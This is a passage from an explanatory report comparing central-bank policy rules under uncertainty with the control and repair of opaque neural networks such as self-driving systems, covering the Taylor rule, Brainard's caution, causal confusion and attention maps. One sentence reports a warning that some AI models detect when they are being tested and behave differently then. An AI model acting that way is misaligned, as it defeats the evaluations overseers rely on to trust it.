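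A toy economy makes the difference visible. Let inflation fall by half a point a year for each point by which the real rate exceeds 2 per cent, and rise in the same way when the real rate is below it. Inflation starts at 4 per cent, and the output gap plays no part:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises 1.5 points per point of inflation | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
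| Rate rises 0.8 points per point of inflation | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

The bank doesn't need to know that the figure is half a point. If it were a quarter, inflation would still fall in the first row and rise in the second, but more slowly.

US history appears to include examples of both rows. Taylor (1999), in *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules*, estimated how the Federal Reserve's rate had moved with inflation and output. The response to inflation was 0.81 in 1960–79, when inflation rose and stayed high, and 1.53 in 1987–97, when inflation was low and steady. Taylor concedes that oil prices and government budgets also differed between the periods. But he argues that the record shows the Federal Reserve gradually learning how to conduct policy, so calmer times did not cause the stronger response.

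The learning seems to have been slow. Taylor quotes Sherman Maisel, who joined the Federal Reserve's board in the 1960s. After eight months and twelve policy meetings, Maisel realised how little he understood of the theory behind its decisions. He wrote, "Nowhere did I find an account of how monetary policy was made". Taylor also says that policymakers regard even simple economic models as black boxes and may find historical episodes more convincing.

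More recent experience complicates the principle. In early 2022 the Federal Reserve's rate was more than 11 points below what the Taylor rule implied, by far the largest deviation that Nakamura and colleagues found. Inflation still came down without a recession. For decades the Bank of Japan has moved its rate much less than the rule prescribes, without losing control of inflation. The central banks that reacted most strongly after the pandemic ended up with the most inflation.

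Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to reputation. Where inflation had been low for thirty years, people went on expecting it to be low, so a temporary shock did not start a spiral. Elsewhere, the central bank had to act forcefully to stop expectations from rising. A trusted bank can therefore wait out a shock that will pass by itself, especially if its actions would take effect only afterwards. But it has to recognise that the shock is temporary, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that this is difficult to demonstrate at the time. They also doubt that waiting would work twice in a short period. A bank that wants to do better than the simple rule needs to know more about the economy than the rule requires.

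### When the measurement is wrong

The rule has a weakness similar to the faulty speedometer. Inflation is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can observe potential output. Economists have to estimate it, and they often revise their estimates years later.

Suppose inflation is 6 per cent and output is at potential. The Taylor rule gives 2 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 10 per cent. If the bank wrongly believes that output is 6 per cent below potential, the rule gives 7 per cent. The real rate is then 1 per cent instead of 4, and the bank stimulates an economy it should restrain.

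Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that following the Taylor rule would not have prevented the inflation of the 1970s, because the estimates of potential output were far too optimistic. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997), he had reconstructed the figures that policymakers had in each quarter of a later period, before any revisions. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), he applied the rule to the official figures published during the 1970s. It produced interest rates not very different from those the Federal Reserve had set.

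This account conflicts with Taylor's, in which the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation. Using the data policymakers had at the time, a 2004 Federal Reserve paper found that the Fed raised interest rates more than one for one with inflation before 1979, and that the damage came from its strong reactions to misjudged unemployment. In the paper's model, a central bank that reacted less to unemployment would have avoided the stagflation of the 1970s, even with the same oil shocks.

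The two sides partly answer different questions. Taylor measured the output gap against a trend calculated from data up to 1997, which nobody had in 1975, so his estimates describe what policy amounted to in hindsight. Orphanides's work is the better guide to what policymakers thought they were doing. His version is also more troubling for the question of understanding, because a controller can have the right rule, apply it faithfully and still fail as a result of an input that is derived from a theory.

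One remedy is to leave the estimate of potential output out of the rule. The common rule that Bobasu and colleagues used in the European central banks' models responds instead to output growth, which statisticians can measure without estimating potential output. When the estimate would have been good, such a rule is somewhat less precise than one that uses it.

### Brainard's smaller dose

How strongly should a controller act when it does not know how well its action works? Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy in this situation differs from the best policy under certainty. In the simplest case:

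action = *b* × target / (*b*² + variance)

The target is the change the controller wants, *b* is its best estimate of the effect of one unit of action, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. The formula minimises the average squared difference between the actual change and the target.

Take a bank that wants to lower inflation by one point. Its best estimate is that one unit of action lowers inflation by one point, so *b* = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.5² = 0.25, and the best action is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, or 80 per cent of the full response. To see why, let the true effect be either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances:

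| Action | If the effect is 0.5 | If the effect is 1.5 | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 too little | 0.5 too much | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 too little | 0.2 too much | 0.20 |

A larger action magnifies any error in the estimate of its effect. A smaller action falls short of the target on average, but its results vary less. If the standard deviation of the effect is as large as the estimate itself, the best action is half of what it would be if the estimate were exact.

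An unforeseen shock, such as a jump in oil prices, gives the bank no such reason to hold back, because it adds the same uncertainty to the outcome whether the bank acts strongly or weakly. The textbook's argument does not distinguish ignorance of coming shocks from ignorance of the mechanism. Both matter to the results, but only ignorance of the mechanism changes the best action, by an amount that the formula gives.

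Not knowing the true effect of its action also does less harm when the bank can act again, because it mostly delays the correction. If the true effect is 0.5, the first action leaves 0.6 points of excess inflation. Repeating the rule on what remains leaves 0.36 points, and then 0.22.

Central bankers adopted Brainard's idea. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Jefferson sees the same logic in the Federal Reserve's decisions of the late 1990s, when unemployment was below most estimates of its natural rate and the usual models implied that interest rates should rise. The chair, Alan Greenspan, suspected that new technology had raised productivity, but he had no hard evidence. He persuaded his colleagues to keep waiting, one meeting at a time. They raised rates only once between 1996 and 1998,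 while the economy added 9.3 million jobs and inflation fell below 2 per cent.

Caution is not always right, however. If high inflation may be self-reinforcing, a small first step can let expectations rise and leave the bank with a bigger problem. Jefferson notes that several theories of decision-making under uncertainty support a stronger response in this case. According to Lane, the ECB moved gradually in 2022 while it was unclear how long the inflation surge would last, then raised rates by 0.75 percentage points twice in a row once the surge was clearly persistent. Brainard's formula assumes that the controller knows roughly how wrong it may be, and that waiting does not change the system.

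### Rules for several models at once

A central bank that distrusts its model can also test a rule in several rival models. A policy optimized for a single model typically responds to everything in that model, including the parts that are wrong. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland say a simple rule should instead come reasonably close to the best result in each model, even if it is not the best in any.

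Lane describes an exercise of this kind at the ECB. Staff simulated three environments: the model as estimated, one in which inflation is more persistent, and one in which demand shocks last longer and interest rates have a stronger effect. They found the best simple rule for each, then tried every rule in every environment. The table gives the loss, a combined measure of how far inflation and output stray from where the bank wants them, as a percentage increase over the best case:

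| Rule designed for | Estimated model | Persistent inflation | Amplified effects | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | 0 | 94 | 86 | 94 |
| Persistent inflation | 6 | 81 | 135 | 135 |
| Amplified effects | 5 | 96 | 77 | 96 |

A bank that wants to avoid the worst outcome chooses the rule with the smallest number in the last column, which is the rule for the estimated model. It doesn't need to know which environment is real, or even how likely each one is.

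But the choice depends on which environments are listed. With only the first two, the worst cases of the first two rules would be 94 and 81, and the bank would choose the rule for persistent inflation, which does worst of all in the third environment. This method tests rules only against environments that somebody thought of, and thinking of them takes some knowledge of how the economy works.

### How much understanding is enough

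Each of these rules uses some knowledge of the mechanism, though far from all of it. In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that many policy questions can be answered without knowing all the structural parameters, the numbers that describe each part of the system. Some combination of them is often enough, and the combination may be much easier to measure. The economist James Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim.

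In the car, the structural parameters are the 2 km/h that each point of throttle adds and the 10 km/h that each point of slope costs. How much of this the driver needs depends on what he wants to do:

| Task | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| Recover 100 km/h on an unknown hill by correcting errors | That gain × engine factor lies between 0 and 2 |
| Set the throttle for 100 km/h before a hill of known slope | The setting on the flat, and the ratio 10 / 2 = 5 |
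| Predict the speed at full throttle on any slope | Both the 2 and the 10 |

For the second task, a driver who has measured the 5 directly gains nothing by learning that it is 10 divided by 2. He would need to know the 10 and the 2 separately only if the answer to some other question depended on something other than their ratio.

The maxim also explains when the Lucas critique applies. In the borrowing example, someone forecasting under the old policy needs only the combined figure of 1.6, but someone advising on a new policy needs the households' own figure of 2.

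This defines "enough understanding" exactly. A person understands a system well enough for a decision if they know the combinations of parameters that determine the best choice, over the range of changes they have to handle. By this standard, the textbook's fourth step is incomplete because it omits both the decision and the range of changes. New shocks matter to the argument because a controller facing a wider range of changes usually needs to know more of the parameters individually.

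### A contest between approaches

A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, tested how much knowing a system's structure helps in controlling it. Weichwald and colleagues ran the competition, called *Learning by Doing*, to bring together researchers from causal inference, control engineering and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It had two tasks, both using simulated systems, and contestants could learn only from recorded data.

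The first task was to control 12 chemical reactions, each with 15 substances and eight controls. The contestants received 20 noisy recordings of each reaction. For each new starting mixture, they had to set the controls once, at the outset, so that the last substance would end near a given concentration. They could not use feedback to correct the settings later. The organisers had also arranged the recordings so that the controls varied with other influences, which made simple correlations misleading.

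The contestants knew the general form of the equations, but not the numbers in them or which substances affected which. The winning team, Ajoo, estimated this network of influences and then the equations. The next two teams trained neural networks to predict the target substance. Lower scores are better:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' solution with the true equations | 0.087 |
| Ajoo | 0.089 |
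| TeamQ (neural network) | 0.339 |
| GuineaPig (neural network) | 0.339 |
| No control at all | 0.969 |

The second task did allow feedback. A controller had to guide the tip of a robot arm along a path, with 200 adjustments in two seconds. There were 24 arms of three basic types, with 50 recorded movements for each. For many of the arms, the organisers had mixed the control signals in unknown proportions, so a signal did not always correspond to a single joint. They also deliberately introduced a distribution shift by using a different kind of path in the test from those in the recordings.

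Ajoo scored 0.92 on a scale where doing nothing scored 100 and a standard controller that knew the true equations scored 1. The team had again started by estimating the system's equations. TeamQ came second with 16.1, using a neural network, and the third team scored 29.5 with simpler approximations.

Weichwald and colleagues concluded that, for such systems, inferring a model and then working out the control seemed better than estimating the effect of the controls directly. They suspected that the assumed structure kept the estimates from becoming inaccurate when conditions changed, and called for more research on when this holds.

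The result is good evidence that structural knowledge helps, at least when data are scarce and the true system belongs to a family already described, but poor evidence that such knowledge is necessary. The neural network that came second in the chemical task still achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement over doing nothing, and the one in the robot task achieved about 85 per cent. Ajoo also did not start with the mechanism of any particular reaction or arm, because a program filled in those details from data.

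Learned controllers have since done well outside simulations. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera, and a neural network sent commands directly to its motors, whereas earlier designs had passed them through a conventional controller. The network learned to fly by trial and error. Its engineers did not write its rule for taking corners, and it could fly well whether or not anyone could read that rule from its weights.

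The Delft team did know a good deal about the drone. They needed a description of how it moves to train the network, and they developed a way to learn this from the drone's own sensors. Like Ajoo, they focused on the system being controlled and left the controller's mechanism opaque. The textbook's central bank also studies the system it controls, the economy, which corresponds to the drone and the air around it. But the textbook's conclusion about the self-driving car concerns the network that drives it, which is the controller.

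## How far a neural network resembles an economy

The textbook's analogy pairs the economy with the network that drives the car. Both are intricate, and both meet new situations. On other points they differ a great deal:

| | An economy | A trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the internal parts | Through surveys and statistics, which often arrive late | Engineers can read every weight and every intermediate result |
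| Freedom to experiment | Small, since mistakes cost people their jobs and savings | Engineers can alter any part of a copy |
| Replaying the same case | Impossible | Possible for any recorded input |
| Length of the record | A few hundred months | Millions of cases, but few of rare events |
| Stability of the mechanism | It can shift at any time, without notice | Fixed between updates, but one update can change every weight |
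| Reaction to the controller | People anticipate policy and adapt to it | Fixed weights don't adapt, but other road users may |
| Agreed parts | Households, firms, banks | None |

### What an engineer can do that an economist cannot

Economists run out of data quickly. *Machine Learning and Central Banks* (Genberg and Karagedikli, 2021) illustrates this with a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. With four variables and four quarters of history for each, every equation has 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 numbers to estimate. A rule of thumb is to have ten observations per number, so the model needs 170 quarters of data, or more than forty years. Interest rates affect prices through far more than four variables.

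A neural network is easier to experiment on than an economy, because engineers can make an exact copy of it. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, quotes Robert Lucas's view that economic theory supplies artificial economies for testing policies that would be "prohibitively expensive" to try on real ones. ECB staff can't rerun 2022 without the rate rises to see how far inflation would have fallen by itself. But an engineer whose car left the road can paint out a shadow in the recorded camera pictures, feed them to a copy of the steering network and see whether the steering angle changes.

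However, the copy reproduces only the network. If the altered copy steers differently, the car's camera would have taken different pictures from then on, and the recording doesn't contain them. To continue the test, the engineer needs a simulator of the road and traffic, which may itself be inaccurate.

### Parts without names

Economists start out knowing parts of the economy, such as households and banks, and they have a theory of how these parts interact. Economic models differ on how readily households postpone spending, but they share the prediction that more expensive credit discourages borrowing.

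A network has no such ready-made parts, though researchers sometimes know which concepts to look for. Liang describes a 2023 experiment with a network that had learned to continue games of Othello without being told the rules. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal values. They knew in advance that the board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a driving network should represent.

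The familiar parts may also be missing. Another network in Liang's survey learned from records of taxi rides in New York and usually found the shortest route. When researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, the map looked little like the city and included streets with physically impossible orientations. The theorems that guarantee an internal model apply to agents that cope with many changes or goals, which is a harder test than planning ordinary routes.

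### From steering to repair

The textbook's passage begins with someone who uses a system to control something else and ends with someone who wants to fix the system. A central bank that raises its rate uses the existing chain from loans to prices, while the engineer wants to change the system itself. In economics, the closest equivalent to her job is reforming the banking system, for example through a law that makes banks hold more capital so that they keep lending in a crisis.

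Genberg and Karagedikli had compared monetary policy with self-driving cars two years before the textbook, but they likened the central bank to the program that drives the car. They argue that driving requires less understanding than monetary policy. The program has to brake for a pedestrian whether she is coming from a cinema or a grocery store, while the right response to inflation depends on its source. Braking also slows the car almost at once, whereas a rate rise takes several quarters to work. And a central bank has to give the public a plausible causal explanation for its decisions, while a self-driving car's decisions need one only if an accident ends up in court.

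This comparison leaves repair aside. If the car fails to brake, somebody has to find out why, or at least make it brake next time. Some of the textbook's premises survive the move from steering to repair better than others:

- *New situations keep arising.* This survives in full, and it is a main reason why networks need repairs.
- *The record is too short.* This becomes much weaker, because engineers can stage or simulate more cases. It still holds for situations that nobody has recorded or imagined.
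- *Nobody understands the mechanism.* This survives in part, since researchers understand some pieces of some networks.
- *Control needs understanding.* This depends on the kind of repair. An engineer who wants to change one faulty part and leave the rest alone has to know where it is. An engineer who retrains the whole network doesn't, though she has to check that nothing else got worse.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe both kinds of repair immediately after the passage about the car. In the first, engineers repeatedly test the model on new collections of difficult images and add such images to its training. In the second, "understand first, fix after", they find out which cues the model relies on, then train it to use cues that also hold elsewhere. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that the first method will ever be finished and write that the second "seems to be the more scalable approach".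 This claim concerns which method takes less work in the long run. It is more plausible than their earlier statement that people cannot fix what they cannot precisely control, and it contradicts that statement.

The change of role also affects what people need to understand. Liang observes that much interpretability research studies how a model uses its inputs and whether people can trust its predictions. Economists build models to learn how the world produces an outcome so that they can intervene. An engineer may need both kinds of knowledge. If a car brakes too late on wet leaves, the fault may lie in how the network processes the image or in the engineers' beliefs about leaves.

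### Retraining and people's reactions

Retraining a network can make engineers' knowledge of it outdated, much as a new policy can make economists' estimates outdated according to the Lucas critique. Suppose engineers discover that a car's network misclassifies long shadows as kerbs, and retrain it on more pictures of shadows. Other things they had learned about the network may no longer be true.

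The cause is different, though. Households change their plans because they foresee the bank's next move, while the network changed because the engineers altered its weights. The engineers can also measure the change by running the same million pictures through both versions, a test economists don't have. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites both a 2005 study that found the critique to be of modest importance for monetary policy models and a 2001 study that concluded that a standard test could not detect the critique's effects in small samples.

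Other road users are a closer match, because they can learn how automated cars behave. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the general problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the outcome it predicts, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. Traffic apps have the same problem, since drivers crowd onto a road that the app has just shown as empty.

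Take an invented crossing where 10 per cent of pedestrians step out in front of a car with a human driver. Engineers train a network on these data, and it expects 10 per cent and brakes readily. Pedestrians notice, and more of them step out:

share who step out = 10 + 0.5 × share the network expects

The true figure is now 15 per cent. The engineers retrain the network to predict 15, and the figure rises to 17.5. After the next round it is 18.75, and it eventually settles at 20, where the prediction is correct even though people react to it. Three economists showed in the 1950s that at least one such prediction exists whenever the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

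Retraining doesn't always find it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2020 theorem showing that repeated retraining settles if people react weakly enough and the measure of error is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. In the example, each retraining halves the remaining gap. Deep networks don't have bowl-shaped errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining would settle for a real car. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that an imperfect model stays in use between rounds. At the crossing, the cars' model would predict fewer people on the road than there are for months.

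If retraining settles on a stable model, it works as a feedback rule, and the engineers never have to learn why pedestrians step out. But that model may not be the best one. Engineers can't tell from the crossing data whether fewer people would step out if the cars drove differently. To find out, they have to try another way of driving or know how pedestrians decide.

Small updates may cause less trouble. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument that the public is slow to notice a modest policy change, so estimates from the old policy remain usable for a while. Pedestrians may be equally slow to notice that cars now brake a fraction of a second later.

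A network can also react to being tested. Amodei warned in January 2026 that some models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently then than in ordinary use.

### Realistic assumptions or good predictions

Economists have long disagreed about whether a model must describe the real mechanism or only predict well. Milton Friedman took the second view in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). He thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions within its own field, and that the most significant theories would have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate" as descriptions. In a passage that Evonomics reproduces, he gives the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that he solves the equations of motion before each one. Nobody believes he does, but he would not be an expert unless he somehow reached much the same result.

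A defender of opaque models can say the same about a network that drives well. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a series of blog posts, compares the two disputes and reviews Friedman's critics. Paul Samuelson objected that a few true conclusions don't show that the assumptions behind them are true, even though true assumptions guarantee true conclusions. Once an economist knows that an assumption is false, the conclusions that depend on it are no longer guaranteed to be true.

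The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered Friedman with an analogy to buying a used car. A good used car is safe, cheap to run and comfortable, so by Friedman's reasoning a buyer should take a test drive and never look under the bonnet. That would be enough if the drive could cover every condition the car will meet. Since it can't, checking the engine may reveal a fault that hasn't yet shown on the road. Hausman thought that examining a theory's parts matters most when economists apply it to new circumstances or revise it after a failure, which are the same two situations that raise concern in the textbook.

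In 1968 Friedman himself judged a theory by its assumptions when he rejected the Phillips curve because of what it assumed about workers' expectations. He could have defended this by saying that his own theory was also a prediction, about a situation that had not yet arisen. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's 1953 essay mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ideas, from which readers can assemble several different positions.

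Liang recounts a medical case that shows how accurate predictions can mislead. Researchers trained several models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. In this report's terms, the pattern was a derived relation, and it would have failed as soon as a hospital used it to send asthma patients home. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned similar patterns that they could not see, so they chose a more transparent model.

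Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, put the dispute to a numerical test. They had data from many groups of people who had stated what sure payment they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. Two opaque algorithms and two economic models learned from some groups and then predicted the answers of others. Within a single group, the opaque algorithms were usually slightly better. Across groups, the researchers divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group directly:

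| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economic model (prospect theory) | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Opaque algorithm (random forest) | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Both methods could perform almost perfectly, but the opaque one had much worse failures. The difference nearly vanished when all the groups had seen the same lotteries, so the opaque algorithms coped with new people but did badly on new lotteries. This supports Hausman's point about unfamiliar inputs, though only for one narrow task in which economists already had a good theory.

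### Opaque forecasts in central banks

The economist Christopher Sims introduced vector autoregressions (VARs) in 1980 to estimate economic relationships from data with few assumptions from theory. According to Genberg and Karagedikli, VARs became influential in central banks only after economists had added enough theory to infer causes from them, and machine learning will need theory added in the same way.

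Joseph described a first step in a 2019 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He had trained a small neural network to forecast unemployment a year ahead. Its errors were about 11 per cent smaller than a linear model's for the UK and about 36 per cent smaller for the US. To see what drove the forecasts, he used Shapley values, which measure how much adding a given variable to the others changes a prediction on average. He found, for instance, that private debt growth affected the forecasts differently above and below its average pace.

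*Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025), also from the Bank, argues that Shapley values are not enough. They are often approximate, and a complicated model produces complicated explanations. A policymaker wants to understand inflation in general, rather than explain a single decision as a credit officer may need to, and this could mean studying thousands of values and their interactions.

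They recommend building economic structure into the model before training, in two ways. The first is to sort the variables into blocks, such as demand and supply. Variables can interact freely within a block, but the forecast is the sum of the trend and each block's contribution. In a hypothetical month, a trend of 2.0 per cent, a demand contribution of 0.7 and a supply contribution of 3.3 would give a forecast of 6.0 per cent. The second is to fix the direction of some effects. Stronger economic activity can never lower predicted inflation in the demand block, and can never raise it in the supply block.

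A model of UK inflation built this way has five blocks, covering domestic demand, domestic supply, foreign demand, foreign supply, and a trend informed by expectations. It forecast as well as less interpretable methods, and it attributes the recent surge to strong supply effects, some extra demand and a rise in the trend. A neural network for US inflation with a similar design forecast better after 2020 than every model it was compared with, including a random forest without blocks. Structure may help here because there is little historical data, and a less flexible model is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

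The blocks make the forecast easier to explain, but Buckmann and Potjagailo acknowledge that these models remain "predictive, reduced-form tools". Such tools summarise how variables have moved together, so a policymaker who reads that demand added 0.7 points still doesn't know how a higher interest rate would have changed that figure.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, uses theory to produce training data. Xu simulated economies with DSGE models, including a 230-variable ECB model, and trained neural networks to predict the next state. The networks were accurate in ordinary times, but after shocks five times the usual size, their errors grew up to about 40-fold. Xu then trained the same kinds of network on an equal amount of simulated data that included rare shocks and untried policies. This roughly halved the more flexible networks' errors after large shocks. Where a new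 policy rule pushed the economy into unfamiliar states, errors fell by a factor of 10 to 280.

The networks were as opaque as before, so the improvement came from the theorists' knowledge of the economy. But in this experiment the theory was true by construction, because the same DSGE models generated both the training data and the test data. A central bank that had trained a network this way in 2019 would have taught it that energy prices pass through slowly, an assumption that failed in 2021.

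## Faults in self-driving cars and what explanations add to finding them

The textbook's example of a system that people cannot control or fix is a car that follows the road in one case but not in another. Engineers have dealt with such faults since at least 1991, and how they found and repaired them shows how much they needed to understand.

### From the camera to the steering wheel

A driving system learned *end to end* uses one network to turn camera pictures into driving commands. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes such a network. The program shrinks each picture to 80 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 38,400 numbers. Five layers of small filters, which respond to local patterns such as edges, turn these into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 numbers in each. Later layers combine the grid with information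 kept from earlier pictures to produce a single number, the curvature of the path the car should take. A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 1/50, or 0.02, and a straight road has a curvature of 0. A formula then converts the curvature into a steering angle for the car and its speed.

The training examples are recordings of human drivers. For each picture, the correct answer is the curve that the driver actually steered.

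The main alternative divides the work between modules. A perception module recognises things that engineers have chosen in advance, such as lane markings and other cars, and a planning module decides how to respond. Many systems add a prediction module, which estimates what other road users will do next. When such a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check what passed between the modules, which is not possible with an end-to-end network. If the perception module's output included no pedestrian, they look for the fault there; otherwise they look in the later modules.

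Modules also limit the planner to the information that engineers thought to include. Kim and Canny discuss an intermediate design in which a network had to output quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and a simple controller used these to steer. They report that this design reduced the accuracy of control by 40 per cent or more.

Both designs are on the road in 2026. In early 2024, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving in its driver-assistance software with an end-to-end network. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its software to regulators as a set of separate functions, including one that predicts what other road users intend to do. Motional, another robotaxi developer, has tested a learned planner alongside a separate safety system that can brake by itself. The designs differ partly in degree, because a module may itself be an opaque network,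 and a modular car can therefore contain several black boxes with readable outputs passed between them.

### The grass and the bridge

Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built one of the first end-to-end systems. In 1991 he was testing it in a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while a computer recorded the camera's pictures and his steering, and then let the network take over. This seemed to work until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

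Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes how he found the cause. He could not find it by inspecting the weights, so he tested how the software responded to many different images. He discovered that the software had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, so it went wrong at the bridge.

The link between grass and direction was a derived relation, like the speed table for Haavelmo's car. It held only while the road had grassy edges. Pomerleau regained control of the Humvee before he understood anything about the fault, and he later found the cause by changing the network's inputs, without decoding its weights.

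The explanation was still useful. Someone who knew only that the Humvee had failed at a bridge would add pictures of bridges to the training data, but knowing about the grass would also let them expect trouble in tunnels, in car parks and on roads with snowy verges before the Humvee drove there.

### More information, worse driving

More varied recordings might have fixed Pomerleau's network. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a fault that can persist even when a network imitates its recordings almost perfectly.

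One illustration uses two identical networks that learn from the same human driver. Network A receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings of the driver well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

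Suppose, for example, that the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty. Each stretch of twenty seconds has 200 pictures, and in each picture the light shows what the driver was doing one picture earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only twice in each stretch, when the driver starts braking and when he stops, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. But when the network drives by this rule, the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

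The network treats the brake indicator light, an effect of braking, as its cause, much as an economist might have concluded that high interest rates cause inflation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Covering the light helps if the network can find the hazard in the rest of the picture. If the driver braked because he heard a siren, a network with only a camera has no correct cue.

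This failure can happen without an outside shock. The light was a good guide while a human was driving, but it became useless once the network's own actions controlled it.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five standard simulated tasks: rocking a car back and forth to get it up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari video games. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, some with access to the expert's previous action and some without. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's moves almost without error in recordings they had not seen.

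When the networks had to act for themselves, those without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the network with more information predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

Wang and colleagues had obtained a similar result for driving in the realistic streets of the video game GTA V. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their figures:

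| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Collision counts varied widely between runs, so that row is less certain than it looks. Still, an engineer who compared the two networks only on recorded data would have chosen the one that drove worse.

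To repair the fault, de Haan and colleagues had a program search for the inputs the network should rely on. Each input may or may not be a cause of the expert's actions, so 30 inputs allow more than a billion combinations (2³⁰). Training a separate network for each is impossible, so the program trained one network to work with any combination. At each training step, it switched off a random selection of inputs and gave the network a list of those that remained.

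The program then intervened by letting the network act with different combinations of inputs, recording the total score of each run, and estimating how much each input helped or harmed. In the brake-light example, runs that ignored the light would score higher, so the program would remove the light from the inputs. In a second version, the expert specified what to do in the situations where the combinations led to the most different actions.

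Using scores from actual runs, the program found the correct inputs for the hill and hopping tasks after tens of runs. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to match it on the hopping task. In the games, another network first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 features. The search then raised performance in Pong and UpNDown to the level of networks trained without the misleading number, though asking the expert did not help in those games. A check on Pong confirmed that the method had kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

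This repair worked without anyone reading the network's weights, but the researchers had to understand the type of fault to design the search. The method also needs features that separate real causes from misleading ones. When the researchers deliberately mixed the features in the hill task, the score fell from −137 to −145, and in the version that asked the expert it fell from −140 to −165. They tested the repair only in simple simulations, where a failed run does no harm. It would be too dangerous to let a real car learn by trial and error whether to ignore pedestrians.

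The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes related cases, including driving networks that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers still disagree about whether to blame causal confusion or the unfamiliar situations that a network's own errors create. Each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert during training, which is expensive. Understanding the type of fault has helped engineers recognise it, but has not given them a general remedy that avoids this expense.

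### Covering parts of the picture

Pomerleau had to try many images to find out what his network was using. Kim and Canny built a method that automates much of this work for each image.

The network has an *attention* step, which assigns a weight to each of the 200 cells in the grid. The weights add up to 1, and a cell with a weight near 0 has almost no influence on the steering. A person can lay the weights over the picture as a heat map, but the map also highlights places that don't matter. For example, the network may give weight to bushes because road signs often stand in that part of the picture.

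A second step removes such places from the map. The program groups the highlighted points into patches, blacks out one patch at a time and runs the network again. It deletes a patch from the map unless blacking it out makes the steering prediction noticeably worse.

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways by day and in clear weather. In the two collections for which they report the count, 62 and 58 per cent of the highlighted patches had no real effect, so anyone who trusted the heat map alone would have been wrong about most of them. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. On one collection, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, compared with 2.54 for a standard network.

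Blacking out a patch of the image is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of a cause than the heat map does. But the network wasn't trained on images with black patches, so the steering may change in response to the patch itself. The finished map also shows only where the influence came from. If it highlights a cyclist, an engineer still doesn't know whether the network would respond the same way to a cyclist in different clothes.

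### Concepts on a display

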